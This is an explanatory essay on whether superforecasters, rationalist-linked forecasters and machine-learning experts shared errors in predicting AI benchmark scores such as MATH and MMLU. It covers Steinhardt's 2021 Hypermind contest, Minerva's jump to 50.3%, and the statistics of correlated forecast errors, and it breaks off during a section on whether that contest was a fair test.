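# Did superforecasters, rationalist-linked forecasters and machine-learning experts make the same mistakes about AI benchmarks?

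## The forecasters, the benchmarks and how a miss is measured

Benchmarks are standard tests for comparing artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and since 2021 several groups have tried to predict the scores. In August of that year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks through the prediction platform Hypermind. On one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems called MATH, the best AI system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022, but the result on that day was 50.3%.

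A miss of that size might only mean that one crowd forecast badly, but other groups made forecasts on similar questions: superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on general questions; forecasters with ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities; and machine learning (ML) researchers. Many of the questions now have answers, so we can check fairly easily whether these groups missed in the same direction. It is harder to establish whether any shared miss came from the same mistaken belief about AI or from something none of them could have foreseen.

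### Who the forecasters are

The word "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won the forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, held from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, thousands of online volunteers answered hundreds of questions about geopolitical events, months to a year ahead. An accompanying AI Impacts blog post reports that the team beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Superforecasters were the volunteers with the best scores. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of a self-selected group. They earned the title through their results on geopolitical questions, not through credentials or predictions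 about ML benchmarks.

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, owns "superforecaster" as a trademark. Strictly, only the people it designates are superforecasters, but many writers use the term for any generalist with a good record. Steinhardt once called Eli Lifland a superforecaster, and Lifland replied that he was not one in the trademarked sense.

Most of the evidence on superforecasters comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and from panels that its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, set up later. The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

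Rationalist-linked forecasters are harder to define as a group. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a website where people discuss how to reason well under uncertainty. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a grave risk. Forecasting is common in both. This group includes Lifland, who published his own forecasts on the 2021 questions, and Samotsvety, a small forecasting group with a strong record that Steinhardt commissioned to make a separate forecast on MATH. The third recurring name is the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland has worked with both Samotsvety and the AI Futures Project, so the three are not independent sources.

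An ML expert is someone who does research on machine learning, with or without forecasting practice. The forecasts of ML experts come from tournaments, surveys and individuals, the most prominent of whom is Steinhardt. For the predictions in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, he and his research group spent an hour together listing considerations, looking up relevant information, making initial forecasts, discussing them and then revising them. That is a modest effort, but much more than goes into the casual remarks from which people often infer what ML researchers expect.

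The experts in the 2022 tournament worked on various threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so only some of them could be ML experts. Even the experts on AI risk did not necessarily train models.

Two crowds fit none of these labels. Hypermind, whose predecessor companies ran prediction markets from 2000 onwards, pays people for accurate forecasts, and between 60 and 70 of them took part in the 2021 contest. Steinhardt has also called them superforecasters, but they were recruited by Hypermind, not Good Judgment. Metaculus is a website where anyone may register and forecast for points and reputation. Sixty people forecast on its question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), and the site pools their answers into one prediction. Some of them may be superforecasters or ML researchers, and a fair number probably read LessWrong,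 so a Metaculus median cannot be taken to represent any one community.

The communities also overlap. A reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quotes figures showing that about 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament and 9% of the superforecasters reported having attended an effective altruism meetup. At least one person forecast both in that tournament and on Hypermind. Steinhardt helped to create two of the benchmarks, has taught forecasting to students and has predicted scores himself. We should expect some agreement between groups that share members or read the same websites, even before they consider AI.

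### Two benchmarks and an Olympiad

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high school competitions, with 5,000 reserved for testing. The problems span seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A program checks whether a system's final answer matches the correct one. In one sample problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can pick. The answer is seven, because there is one pair of yellow marbles and six pairs of different colours.

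The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 3.0% to 6.9% of the problems right. The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A doctoral student in computer science who did not especially like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

The same paper estimated that a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to reach 40% if accuracy kept rising with model size at the observed rate. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model in the tests, had 1.75 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Hendrycks and colleagues called such a size impractical and concluded that large gains would need new algorithms. A Google model passed 50% fifteen months after the paper appeared, although anyone who read it in 2021 had reasonable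 grounds to expect low scores for years.

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is broader, and most of it depends more on knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues assembled its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. One high school mathematics question asks how many daps equal 42 baps if 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The answer is 40, because 42 baps equal 70 yaps, and 70 yaps equal 40 daps.

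When MMLU came out, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained specifically to answer questions, scored 48.9%. Crowd workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score 89.8% in their own fields. MMLU scores therefore started much closer to the ceiling than MATH scores did, which left less room for a large miss.

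The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for pre-university students rather than an ordinary benchmark. Contestants from more than 100 countries attempt three problems on each of two days and must write out proofs. The first problem, in 1959, was to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any natural number n. Three times the denominator minus twice the numerator equals 1, so no number greater than 1 divides both. Modern problems are far harder. About half the contestants receive a medal, and a small minority receive gold. When forecasters began predicting when AI would reach gold level, no system had reached even bronze. AI systems performed at gold level in July 2025.

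### What counts as the result

For MATH and MMLU, forecasters predicted the state-of-the-art score, which is the highest score that any AI system has reached by a given date. Because this score can never fall, a forecast can be proved too low long before its deadline, but it can be proved too high only at the deadline. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model Chinchilla, reports 67.6% on MMLU, already above the 63.4% that forecasters had predicted for June 2023. The paper calls this prediction an "expert forecast", although it came from the Hypermind crowd.

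Resolution means settling a question by its stated rules once the outcome is known, and those rules can greatly affect the result. The MATH question for June 2023 resolved at 69.6%, based on an OpenAI paper. That paper also described a method that improved accuracy by about 10%, but it did not count because it was trained on data that the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, another team reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. A member of the group behind MATH objected that the benchmark assumes no calculator, and that a simple script can try a thousand candidate answers and pick the one that works.

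Deadlines matter just as much. Google's researchers released their 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due, and Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the estimate of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high, and the best-known underestimate of AI progress would have been a mild overestimate. This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from any single question.

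Some questions never resolve cleanly. The funder Open Philanthropy published an analysis of 111 AI questions on Metaculus, 69 of which had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

### Direction and surprise

The simplest measure of a miss is the signed error, the forecast minus the outcome. In the opening case it is 12.7 − 50.3 = −37.6 percentage points. A negative value means that the forecaster underestimated AI progress, and a positive value means that they overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores a survey in which the median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing software faults, was 88%. The result was 80.9%, so the signed error is +7.1 percentage points. For the Olympiad, the forecast is a date, so the error is the outcome minus the forecast, which keeps negative values for underestimates of progress. A forecaster who expected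 gold in 2030 gets 2025 − 2030 = −5 years.

Signed error ignores how sure the forecaster was. In most of these contests, people give a probability distribution, dividing 100% of probability among the possible scores, with more on those they find likely. A figure such as 12.7% only summarizes that distribution. Two people can both forecast 12.7% while one thinks a score above 20% is nearly impossible and the other thinks a score of 50% is a real possibility. If the actual score is 50%, both have the same signed error, even though the second person was much less wrong.

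The outcome percentile captures this difference. It is the place of the actual result within the forecaster's own distribution. At the 50th percentile, half the forecaster's probability lay below the result, and at the 99th almost all of it did. In Steinhardt's July 2022 forecasts for June 2023, the MATH result came in at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th. He had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU, but neither result was a real surprise. For Olympiad dates the scale is reversed, because a gold medal that comes earlier than expected falls at a low percentile. Even a forecaster whose stated uncertainty is right will see a result above the 95th percentile on about one question in twenty, so a run of high percentiles is much stronger evidence of a forecasting error than a single one.

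Published results often leave out both measures and give only the probability a group gave to the actual outcome. A low probability means the outcome surprised the group, but it does not by itself show whether the group's forecast was too high or too low. Suppose a score falls between 80% and 90%, and three imaginary forecasters had each given that range a probability of 10%.

| Forecaster | Probability below 80% | Probability of 80–90% | Probability above 90% | Direction of the miss |
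|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | Too low |
| B | 45% | 10% | 45% | None |
| C | 5% | 10% | 85% | Too high |

Forecaster B thought that progress on the test would either stall or bring scores close to the maximum. This was a poor forecast, but it was neither too high nor too low overall. The outcome fell towards one tail of the distribution only for A and C, so only their misses have a direction that can be compared with other forecasters' misses.

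The Forecasting Research Institute reports its tournament results as the probability each group gave to the actual outcome. Superforecasters gave the MATH outcome 9.3% and domain experts gave it 21.4%. The direction of the miss comes from a separate statement that the models scored significantly higher than participants had anticipated. For the Olympiad, the direction can be inferred from the dates. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to an AI winning gold in July 2025. Only the 2023 and 2024 contests could have produced an earlier gold, so almost all the remaining 97.7% must have been assigned to later years or to never.

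## What theory says agreement in error can show

A signed error such as the −37.6 points on MATH lumps several causes together. To separate them, we can write a group's error on one question as a sum:

error = average bias + common shock + group-specific part + noise

The average bias is how far a group's forecasts miss in one direction, on average, over many questions. The common shock is an error that is the same for every group on a given question, because it comes from an event none of them could have foreseen. The group-specific part affects only one group's error on one question, perhaps because one of its members had heard about an unreleased model. Noise is the part of the error that would have been different if the same people had made the forecast on another day.

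The −37.6 points could be the sum of a bias of −10, a common shock of −25, a group-specific part of +2 and noise of −4.6, or they could equally come entirely from a common shock. That question alone is not enough to tell which.

### Bias and correlation are different things

"The groups made the same mistakes" can mean that they all tended to miss in the same direction (shared bias) or that their errors rose and fell together from question to question (error correlation). A correlation measures how errors vary around each group's own average, so the average itself doesn't affect it. Here are two invented pairs of groups, with their signed errors in percentage points.

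| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average error | Correlation within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | −8 | −12 | −8 | −10 | 0 |
| B | −12 | −12 | −8 | −8 | −10 | 0 |
| C | −10 | +10 | −6 | +6 | 0 | 0.97 |
| D | −12 | +8 | −4 | +8 | 0 | 0.97 |

A and B underestimated progress on every question, by 10 points on average, but their errors are uncorrelated. C and D have almost perfectly correlated errors and no bias. All four groups were too low by similar amounts on the first question, so someone who saw only that question could not tell the two pairs apart.

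With enough questions, researchers can estimate the parts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) did this for the IARPA tournament in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They explain the three components with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Without any other information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should answer 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Those answers vary with the outcome, and this useful variation is information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks that the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also switches between 0% and 50%, but the switching has nothing to do with the outcome, so it is noise.

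Satopää and colleagues then compared superforecasters with untrained individuals on 140 questions, 30 days before each resolved. They coded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. On the model's internal scale, untrained individuals had a bias of +0.36, meaning they gave change too much probability. Superforecasters had a bias of −0.09, with an interval that easily included zero. Neither group, then, showed a clear habit of expecting too little change. If both later expected too little progress in AI, a general attachment to the status quo would not obviously explain it. The comparison is loose, though, because the tournament questions had yes-or-no answers, stayed open for at most 180 days and mostly concerned world affairs.

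In the same analysis, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.08 and untrained individuals 0.19. The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Lower noise accounted for the largest part of the gap, ahead of lower bias and better information. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. An ordinary crowd can therefore close much of the gap with superforecasters by averaging its answers, but any bias its members share will remain.

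These estimates required a lot of data. The groups in the 2021 analysis answered between 87 and 191 questions, and in a simulation by Satopää and colleagues, estimates were much less certain with ten questions than with two hundred. Steinhardt's first contest covered only four benchmarks.

### How much a correlated forecaster adds

Suppose that n forecasters have no bias, that the error of each has variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation r. Now add up the errors. The variance of the total contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². To get the variance of the average, we divide by n²:

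variance of the average error = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If the forecasters were independent, m of them would give an average with variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For three groups whose errors correlate at 0.6, the effective number is 3/2.2, or about 1.4. If each group's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, averaging three independent groups reduces it to 11.5 points, but at a correlation of 0.6 it falls only to 17.1, an improvement of less than three points over a single group.

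Larger crowds do not help much. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 1.67 for a correlation of 0.6. At that correlation, the 60 people who forecast MATH on Metaculus would count as 1.65 independent forecasters, and another thousand like them would add almost nothing. Adding a fourth group with the same correlation raises the effective number of our three from 1.36 to 1.43, but adding one whose errors are independent of the others raises it to 2.1. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit Robin Hogarth with showing that new experts are most valuable when they lower the average correlation within the panel.

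These figures concern only variance. If every group has a bias of −10 points, their average also has a bias of −10 points, regardless of how many groups there are or how correlated they are.

The argument applies to questions as well as to people. One new model can set records on several benchmarks in the same week, so a forecaster who failed to expect that model will get all of them wrong. Four questions whose errors correlate at 0.6 give about as much evidence about a forecaster's average bias as 1.4 independent questions. Satopää and colleagues could reasonably treat their events as independent, since a bond yield has little to do with the Syrian civil war. Treating scores that depend on the same few AI models as independent would be a mistake.

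Broomell and Budescu collected correlations between forecasters from older studies: they averaged 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff who estimated *Time* magazine's annual advertising pages, and ranged from 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. We cannot simply put these numbers into the formula. The *Time* figure, for one, measures how closely the estimates moved together, while the formula uses the correlation between errors. When results vary widely, say from 20 to 80, two accurate forecasters' estimates will correlate almost perfectly even if their small errors are unrelated.

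### Forecasts on one side of the truth

For any set of forecasts, an exact identity links the error of the average to the errors of the individuals:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Suppose the actual score is 50% and three groups forecast 10%, 20% and 30%. Their squared errors are 1,600, 900 and 400, which average 966.7. The forecasts have a mean of 20% and a spread of 66.7. Subtracting the spread from the average squared error gives 900, which is the square of the mean forecast's 30-point error.

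Suppose instead that the groups forecast 45%, 55% and 65%. They disagree as much as before, with a spread of 66.7, but their squared errors are 25, 25 and 225, which average 91.7. The squared error of the average forecast is 25, so averaging removes 73% of the average squared error, compared with 7% in the previous example.

The new forecasts differ because they lie on both sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. They point out that when two estimates bracket the truth, their average must do better than the average judge on measures such as absolute error. In the example with 45%, 55% and 65%, the groups miss by 8.3 points on average and their mean misses by 5. With 10%, 20% and 30%, the groups miss by 30 points on average and so does their mean. In Larrick and Soll's experiments, many people underrated averaging because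 they assumed that the average of two opinions would be no more accurate than a typical one of them. That assumption is correct for absolute error when everyone errs in the same direction.

Forecasters who all err in the same direction have therefore failed to bracket the outcome. Someone who averaged the forecasts of superforecasters, ML experts and rationalist-linked forecasters would have gained little protection against an error that all three groups made. Nor could they have detected the error from the spread of the forecasts, which was the same in both examples.

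### How often three groups should miss together

Unanimous misses are also less remarkable than they look. Suppose that three groups have jointly normal errors and no bias. For two such groups, the chance of missing on the same side is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. To get from two groups to three, count the pairs that agree. If all three groups miss on the same side, three pairs agree; otherwise exactly one pair does. Writing P for the chance of a unanimous miss, the expected number of agreeing pairs is 3P + (1 − P), and it must also equal three times the chance for a single pair. Solving for P gives:

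chance that all three miss on the same side = 1/4 + 3 × arcsin(r) / (2π)

| Error correlation | Effective number of three groups | Limit for a very large number of groups | Chance that three groups miss on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | none | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 3.33 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.67 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 78% |

If three groups' errors were independent, all three would miss in the same direction on a quarter of questions, as often as three tossed coins all land the same way. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would do so on more than two thirds. The calculation assumes no bias toward overestimating or underestimating progress, so half of these unanimous misses should be overestimates.

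Shared bias can produce just as much unanimity without any correlation between the groups' errors. If three groups err independently and each has a downward bias equal to the standard deviation of its errors, each forecasts too low on 84% of questions, and all three do so on 60%. Three unbiased groups whose errors have a correlation of 0.67 also all miss in the same direction on 60% of questions, but they are all too low on only 30%.

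One unanimous underestimate is twice as likely under that shared bias as under that correlation, which is only weak evidence of the bias. Five in a row, on unrelated questions, are about 30 times as likely. But if a single new model determined the outcome of all five questions, the evidence is closer in strength to one underestimate than to five independent ones.

### Everyone can be surprised without having made a mistake

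We should expect good forecasters' errors to be correlated, because they read the same papers, know the same past scores, and cannot see the future. The 25% is therefore not a suitable baseline, and greater agreement is not necessarily a sign of common prejudice.

In a simple example, a score depends on five independent things: public knowledge, three private facts, each known to a different one of three groups, and later events that no one can foresee. Each group uses everything it knows and holds no false beliefs, so its error comes only from the two private facts it lacks and from the later events. Any two groups both lack the third group's private fact. If the private facts matter equally and later events have no effect, this alone gives the two groups' errors a correlation of 0.5. If the later events instead have twice the variance of a single private fact, the correlation is 0.75, and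 all three groups miss on the same side about 65% of the time. If the groups have no private facts, their forecasts are identical and they always miss together.

People may also agree because they rely on the same evidence, even when they disagree about its importance. Broomell and Budescu model each expert's estimate as a weighted sum of cues, such as test results or past performance, plus random error. Over most of the range they examined, the correlation between the cues affected agreement more than the similarity of the experts' weights did. They also tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts, who judged the value of unnamed players from a few statistics. The experts' judgments correlated at 0.88 in the group whose statistics correlated most strongly, at 0.74, and at 0.61 in the group whose statistics correlated at only 0.27. The test was small, and the groups also differed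 in the number or kind of statistics they saw. Still, it is a reason to be careful with AI forecasts. Two communities with quite different theories of AI may predict similar scores because past results, model sizes and published extrapolations all point to similar scores.

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng, in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), divide each economic forecaster's error into an individual part and a part common to the whole panel, such as the error caused by an unexpected recession. They show that the panel's uncertainty equals the disagreement among its members plus the perceived variability of future common shocks, so disagreement alone understates uncertainty. If we subtract one group's error from another's on the same question, the outcome cancels out and only the difference between their forecasts remains, so the comparison can't reveal a shock that hit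 both groups. Close agreement before a result therefore gives no assurance that the result will be close to the forecasts.

Shared errors are hardest to interpret after a rare breakthrough. Suppose a benchmark score will be 15% next year without a new technique and 55% with one, and the technique has a 10% chance of arriving. Three groups that know this will each expect a score of 19%, which is 36 points too low if the technique arrives. Suppose three other groups share an unfounded belief that the technique is nearly impossible and give it a 1% chance. They will expect 15.4%, which is 39.6 points too low. The errors are nearly the same size in both cases, although only the second three groups reasoned badly.

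The stated probabilities help, because an outcome counts more heavily against a group's beliefs if the group gave it a 1% chance than if the group gave it 10%. But 1% events do happen, and people are more likely to write about a question where one did than about the many that went roughly as expected.

Contests usually publish medians, which can be somewhat too low on average even when forecasters have judged every probability correctly. This happens when there is a small chance of a much higher score. The well-informed groups in this example have a median of 15% and an expected score of 19%. Over many independent questions of this kind, their medians would be exactly right nine times out of ten and 40 points too low the other time, for an average error of −4 points. Their expected scores would have an average error of zero.

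The sum of four parts does not solve the problem either. If a mistaken belief affects forecasts on all questions, it appears as average bias. If it affects only mathematics, it moves all the groups together on mathematics questions and looks just like a common shock. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the information available on the day of the forecast gave good reason to predict a different result. If the relevant evidence had been public for months and every group overlooked it, the miss was not an unforeseeable shock. A few successful forecasters do not prove that the result was foreseeable, because in a crowd of 60 with varied opinions someone will often be near the right answer by luck.

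### Telling a common shock from a shared assumption

Since one outcome cannot decide between the two explanations, we have to look for other consequences of each. Five kinds of evidence could help.

Unforeseeable events should not keep surprising forecasters in the same direction year after year. If a group's stated probabilities are sound, each result has an even chance of landing above the group's median, so the chance of four such results in four independent periods is 1 in 16. For four results above the 90th percentile, it is 1 in 10,000. Periods count as independent only if forecasters knew the earlier result before making the later forecast. Steinhardt's July 2022 predictions meet this condition, since he already knew the June result. Forecasts made on the same day for two deadlines do not, because a single early breakthrough could raise both results. Repeated misses in the same direction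 are evidence against bad luck, but if the misses stop, the earlier ones may still have come from a mistaken belief that the forecasters later gave up.

**Selectivity.** An assumption is about something specific, so it should lead to errors on some types of question and not on others. People who believe that language models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning should forecast too low on mathematics but be much more accurate on tests of factual knowledge. A general acceleration, caused for example by an unexpected rise in spending, should affect both. But shocks can be selective too. A new training method may help mathematics and little else. The evidence for an assumption is stronger if someone names the vulnerable question types before seeing the results. Comparing errors in percentiles is also better than comparing them in points, because MMLU scores started much closer to their ceiling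 than MATH scores did.

**Strength of belief.** If an assumption caused the miss, those who held it most firmly should have missed by more. A common shock cannot produce this pattern by itself, since it adds the same amount to every error on a question. But the outcome cancels out when we compare two forecasters' errors on one question, so we learn only that believers forecast lower than doubters. After any surprisingly high score, whoever forecast lower will look worse, including people whose caution would have been right in most years. The link between belief and error therefore has to persist over several separate outcomes. We also need a measure of the belief from before the result, and some check that the firm believers were not simply less informed about AI.

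**Predictable revisions.** A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. If you expect to raise your forecast next month, you already have a reason to raise it today. A forecast that rises from 15% to 20%, 26% and 33% after successive results suggests that the forecaster keeps treating evidence of a trend as a string of exceptions. By contrast, in the breakthrough example above, six months without the new technique should halve its remaining chance to about 5% and lower the expected score from 19% to 17%. If the technique then appears, the forecast should jump to 55%. Sound forecasts of a rare advance therefore fall slowly while nothing happens and occasionally rise sharply. This reasoning holds strictly for expected scores and only approximately for medians. On an open platform, the crowd's forecast can also rise gradually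 because new people have joined, even if no individual has revised anything.

**Stated reasons.** Written explanations can show a belief directly, whereas the other tests infer it from numbers. If forecasters in several communities wrote before the deadline that a high score would need a new kind of algorithm, and it came without one, that is direct evidence of a shared mistaken belief. Explanations written after the result are much weaker evidence, because people who know the answer tend to reconstruct their reasons around it. Even with earlier explanations, a forecaster may have settled on a number by instinct and then looked for arguments, and a reader who knows the outcome may pick out only the arguments that seem to explain the miss. Forecasters also seldom write down what everyone around them takes for granted, so the absence of a belief from their explanations is only weak evidence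 that they did not hold it.

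## The 2021 contest with paid forecasters

Steinhardt's contest ran on Hypermind from August to the end of September 2021. Forecasters predicted the state-of-the-art score on four benchmarks for 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognise simple actions in short videos, such as someone putting a cup on a table. The fourth uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, including cats and trucks. An attacker changes each photograph slightly to fool an image classifier, and the score is the percentage of photographs that the classifier still labels correctly.

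Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, spread over the four dates. Hypermind pays under a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probabilities they really believe. Under the Brier score, which is one such rule, someone who thinks an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they say 50%, and 0.30 if they say 100%.

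Steinhardt later wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasts, probably by paying the platform directly. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021) lists a $147,180 contract for forecasts on AI development, probably the same money. Steinhardt guessed that without this funding he would have gone to Good Judgment. The contest would then have tested superforecasters in the strict sense, and we would have their forecasts from before the large jump in MATH scores.

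### The results of June 2022

The table compares the crowd's point forecasts with the results. A 90% interval is the range that holds the middle 90% of a forecaster's probability.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | −37.6 | Far above the middle, outside the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | −10.4 | Far above the middle, outside the 90% interval |
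| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | −2.3 | Above the middle, inside the 90% interval |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | +3.8 | Below the middle, inside the 90% interval |

The crowd underestimated progress on three of the four benchmarks. Its average signed error is −11.6 points, or −3.0 without MATH.

The crowd expected too much progress in image robustness on CIFAR-10. This is evidence against reading the MATH result as a sign of general pessimism about AI, which should have made the robustness forecast too low as well. One modest overestimate can't rule out general pessimism, since an unlucky year for robustness research could have hidden it. But the errors fit better with the forecasters underestimating language models in particular, because both large misses were on tests of language models and the video forecast was nearly right.

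A mistaken belief about language models could explain that pattern, but so could an unexpected burst of work on them, which would have raised MATH and MMLU scores together and done little for CIFAR-10. Steinhardt was worried because robustness, which he regards as a safety property, had improved more slowly than expected while the models' abilities had improved faster than expected.

The two large misses also developed differently. On MATH, the record stayed near 7% until the last day. On MMLU, *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* lists a score of 60.0% for DeepMind's Gopher on 8 December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed. That score already exceeded the forecast for the following June, and Chinchilla raised the record to 67.5% in March, so the MMLU error didn't depend on one model or one date.

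### How Minerva reached 50.3%

The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). Minerva was a large language model trained first on general text and then on technical content, and it used no calculator or other outside tool. It also correctly answered nearly a third of more than two hundred undergraduate problems in physics, biology, chemistry, economics and other sciences.

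Steinhardt's research group broke down the method in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Google's researchers started with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and trained it on a further 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from research papers and mathematical web pages. Earlier collections of web text had often left out the formulas, but Google's kept them. The researchers also used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its working before it answers. They had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer. Wrong attempts tend to produce different answers, so the right answer often wins the vote even when most attempts fail.

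Voting added almost 17 points. Without it, Minerva would have solved about a third of the problems, still far above the forecast of 12.7%. Size made less difference, with the full model scoring about 7 points more than a version with 62 billion parameters.

Minerva was only about three times as large as GPT-3, far smaller than the size Hendrycks and colleagues had projected for a score of 40%. In a sense they were right that large gains would need new algorithms, because most of Minerva's gain came from training on better data, writing out its working and taking the most common of many answers. But these were fairly simple additions to an existing kind of model, and they took little more than a year to arrive.

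In September 2021, forecasters could hardly have based their numbers on chain-of-thought prompting, which began in earnest with PaLM, published by Google in April 2022. But they could have looked at how fast scores had risen on older language tests. The AI researcher Owain Evans pointed out that the best score on one of these, LAMBADA, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH. He thought that even a score of 80% on MATH had deserved a probability above 5%, though he admitted he was saying so with hindsight. Lifland wrote in his *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he had given too little weight to such precedents, including SuperGLUE, a test on which AI systems passed human performance in about a year and a half.

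These precedents were public before the contest. They don't show that forecasters should have expected 50%, but they were a reason to assign more probability to a sudden jump, so the crowd's mistake was partly overconfidence.

### What Lifland, Samotsvety and Steinhardt expected

Lifland, who writes on LessWrong as elifland, posted his forecasts on 26 September 2021, a few days before the contest closed. His forecasts were slower than the crowd's on every question about the speed of progress, including all four benchmarks. He thought MATH looked extremely challenging and doubted the crowd's forecast for 2025. He also thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to the crowd, since anyone could enter the contest.

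Steinhardt later wrote that 50.3% was even further out in Lifland's distribution than in the crowd's. He illustrated this with a chart of the wrong forecast, but Lifland replied that the correct chart didn't really make his forecast look better and that his prediction had been "quite poor".

Lifland was an experienced forecaster. *Personal forecasting retrospective* reports that he ranked first on the overall leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting platform, and ninth on Metaculus's. In Hypermind's 2022 round he came 70th of 146, slightly above the median, even though he missed badly on MATH and MMLU, so many others must have missed badly too. His general caution may also have helped him on CIFAR-10, where a forecast slightly below the crowd's would have been closer to the result.

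Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, choosing the group for its track record and interest in AI. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a 25% chance to the best score in 2026 being higher than that. The best score can't fall, so a consistent forecaster could not have given more than about 25% to reaching 50.3% by June 2022, and would presumably have given much less.

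The crowd predicted 21% on MATH for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. These forecasts turned out to be far too low, but in August 2021 Steinhardt found them surprisingly high. "This still just seems wild to me", he wrote, and he wondered how the forecasters had reached their numbers. He gave no forecast of his own, but he wasn't sure that even the top of his range for 2025 would have included 50%. He decided to trust the crowd over himself and raised his expectations for AI.

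From this, Steinhardt inferred that the typical ML researcher would have done worse still. He reasoned that he had expected less progress than the crowd, and that the typical ML researcher expected less than he did. His own words from 2021 support the first claim, but the second rests on impressions. He thought his predictions were somewhat more aggressive than the median researcher's, while some of his students said "much more". When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was too far beyond what ML models could do. Steinhardt acknowledged that nobody had collected ML researchers' forecasts in advance, so the evidence on ML experts for the June 2022 results consists of one researcher's written surprise and some remembered conversations.

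### Was the contest a fair test?

A badly designed contest could also have produced a miss this large. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, a talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics, Steinhardt (2022) set out to discuss what people should and should not conclude from the miss.

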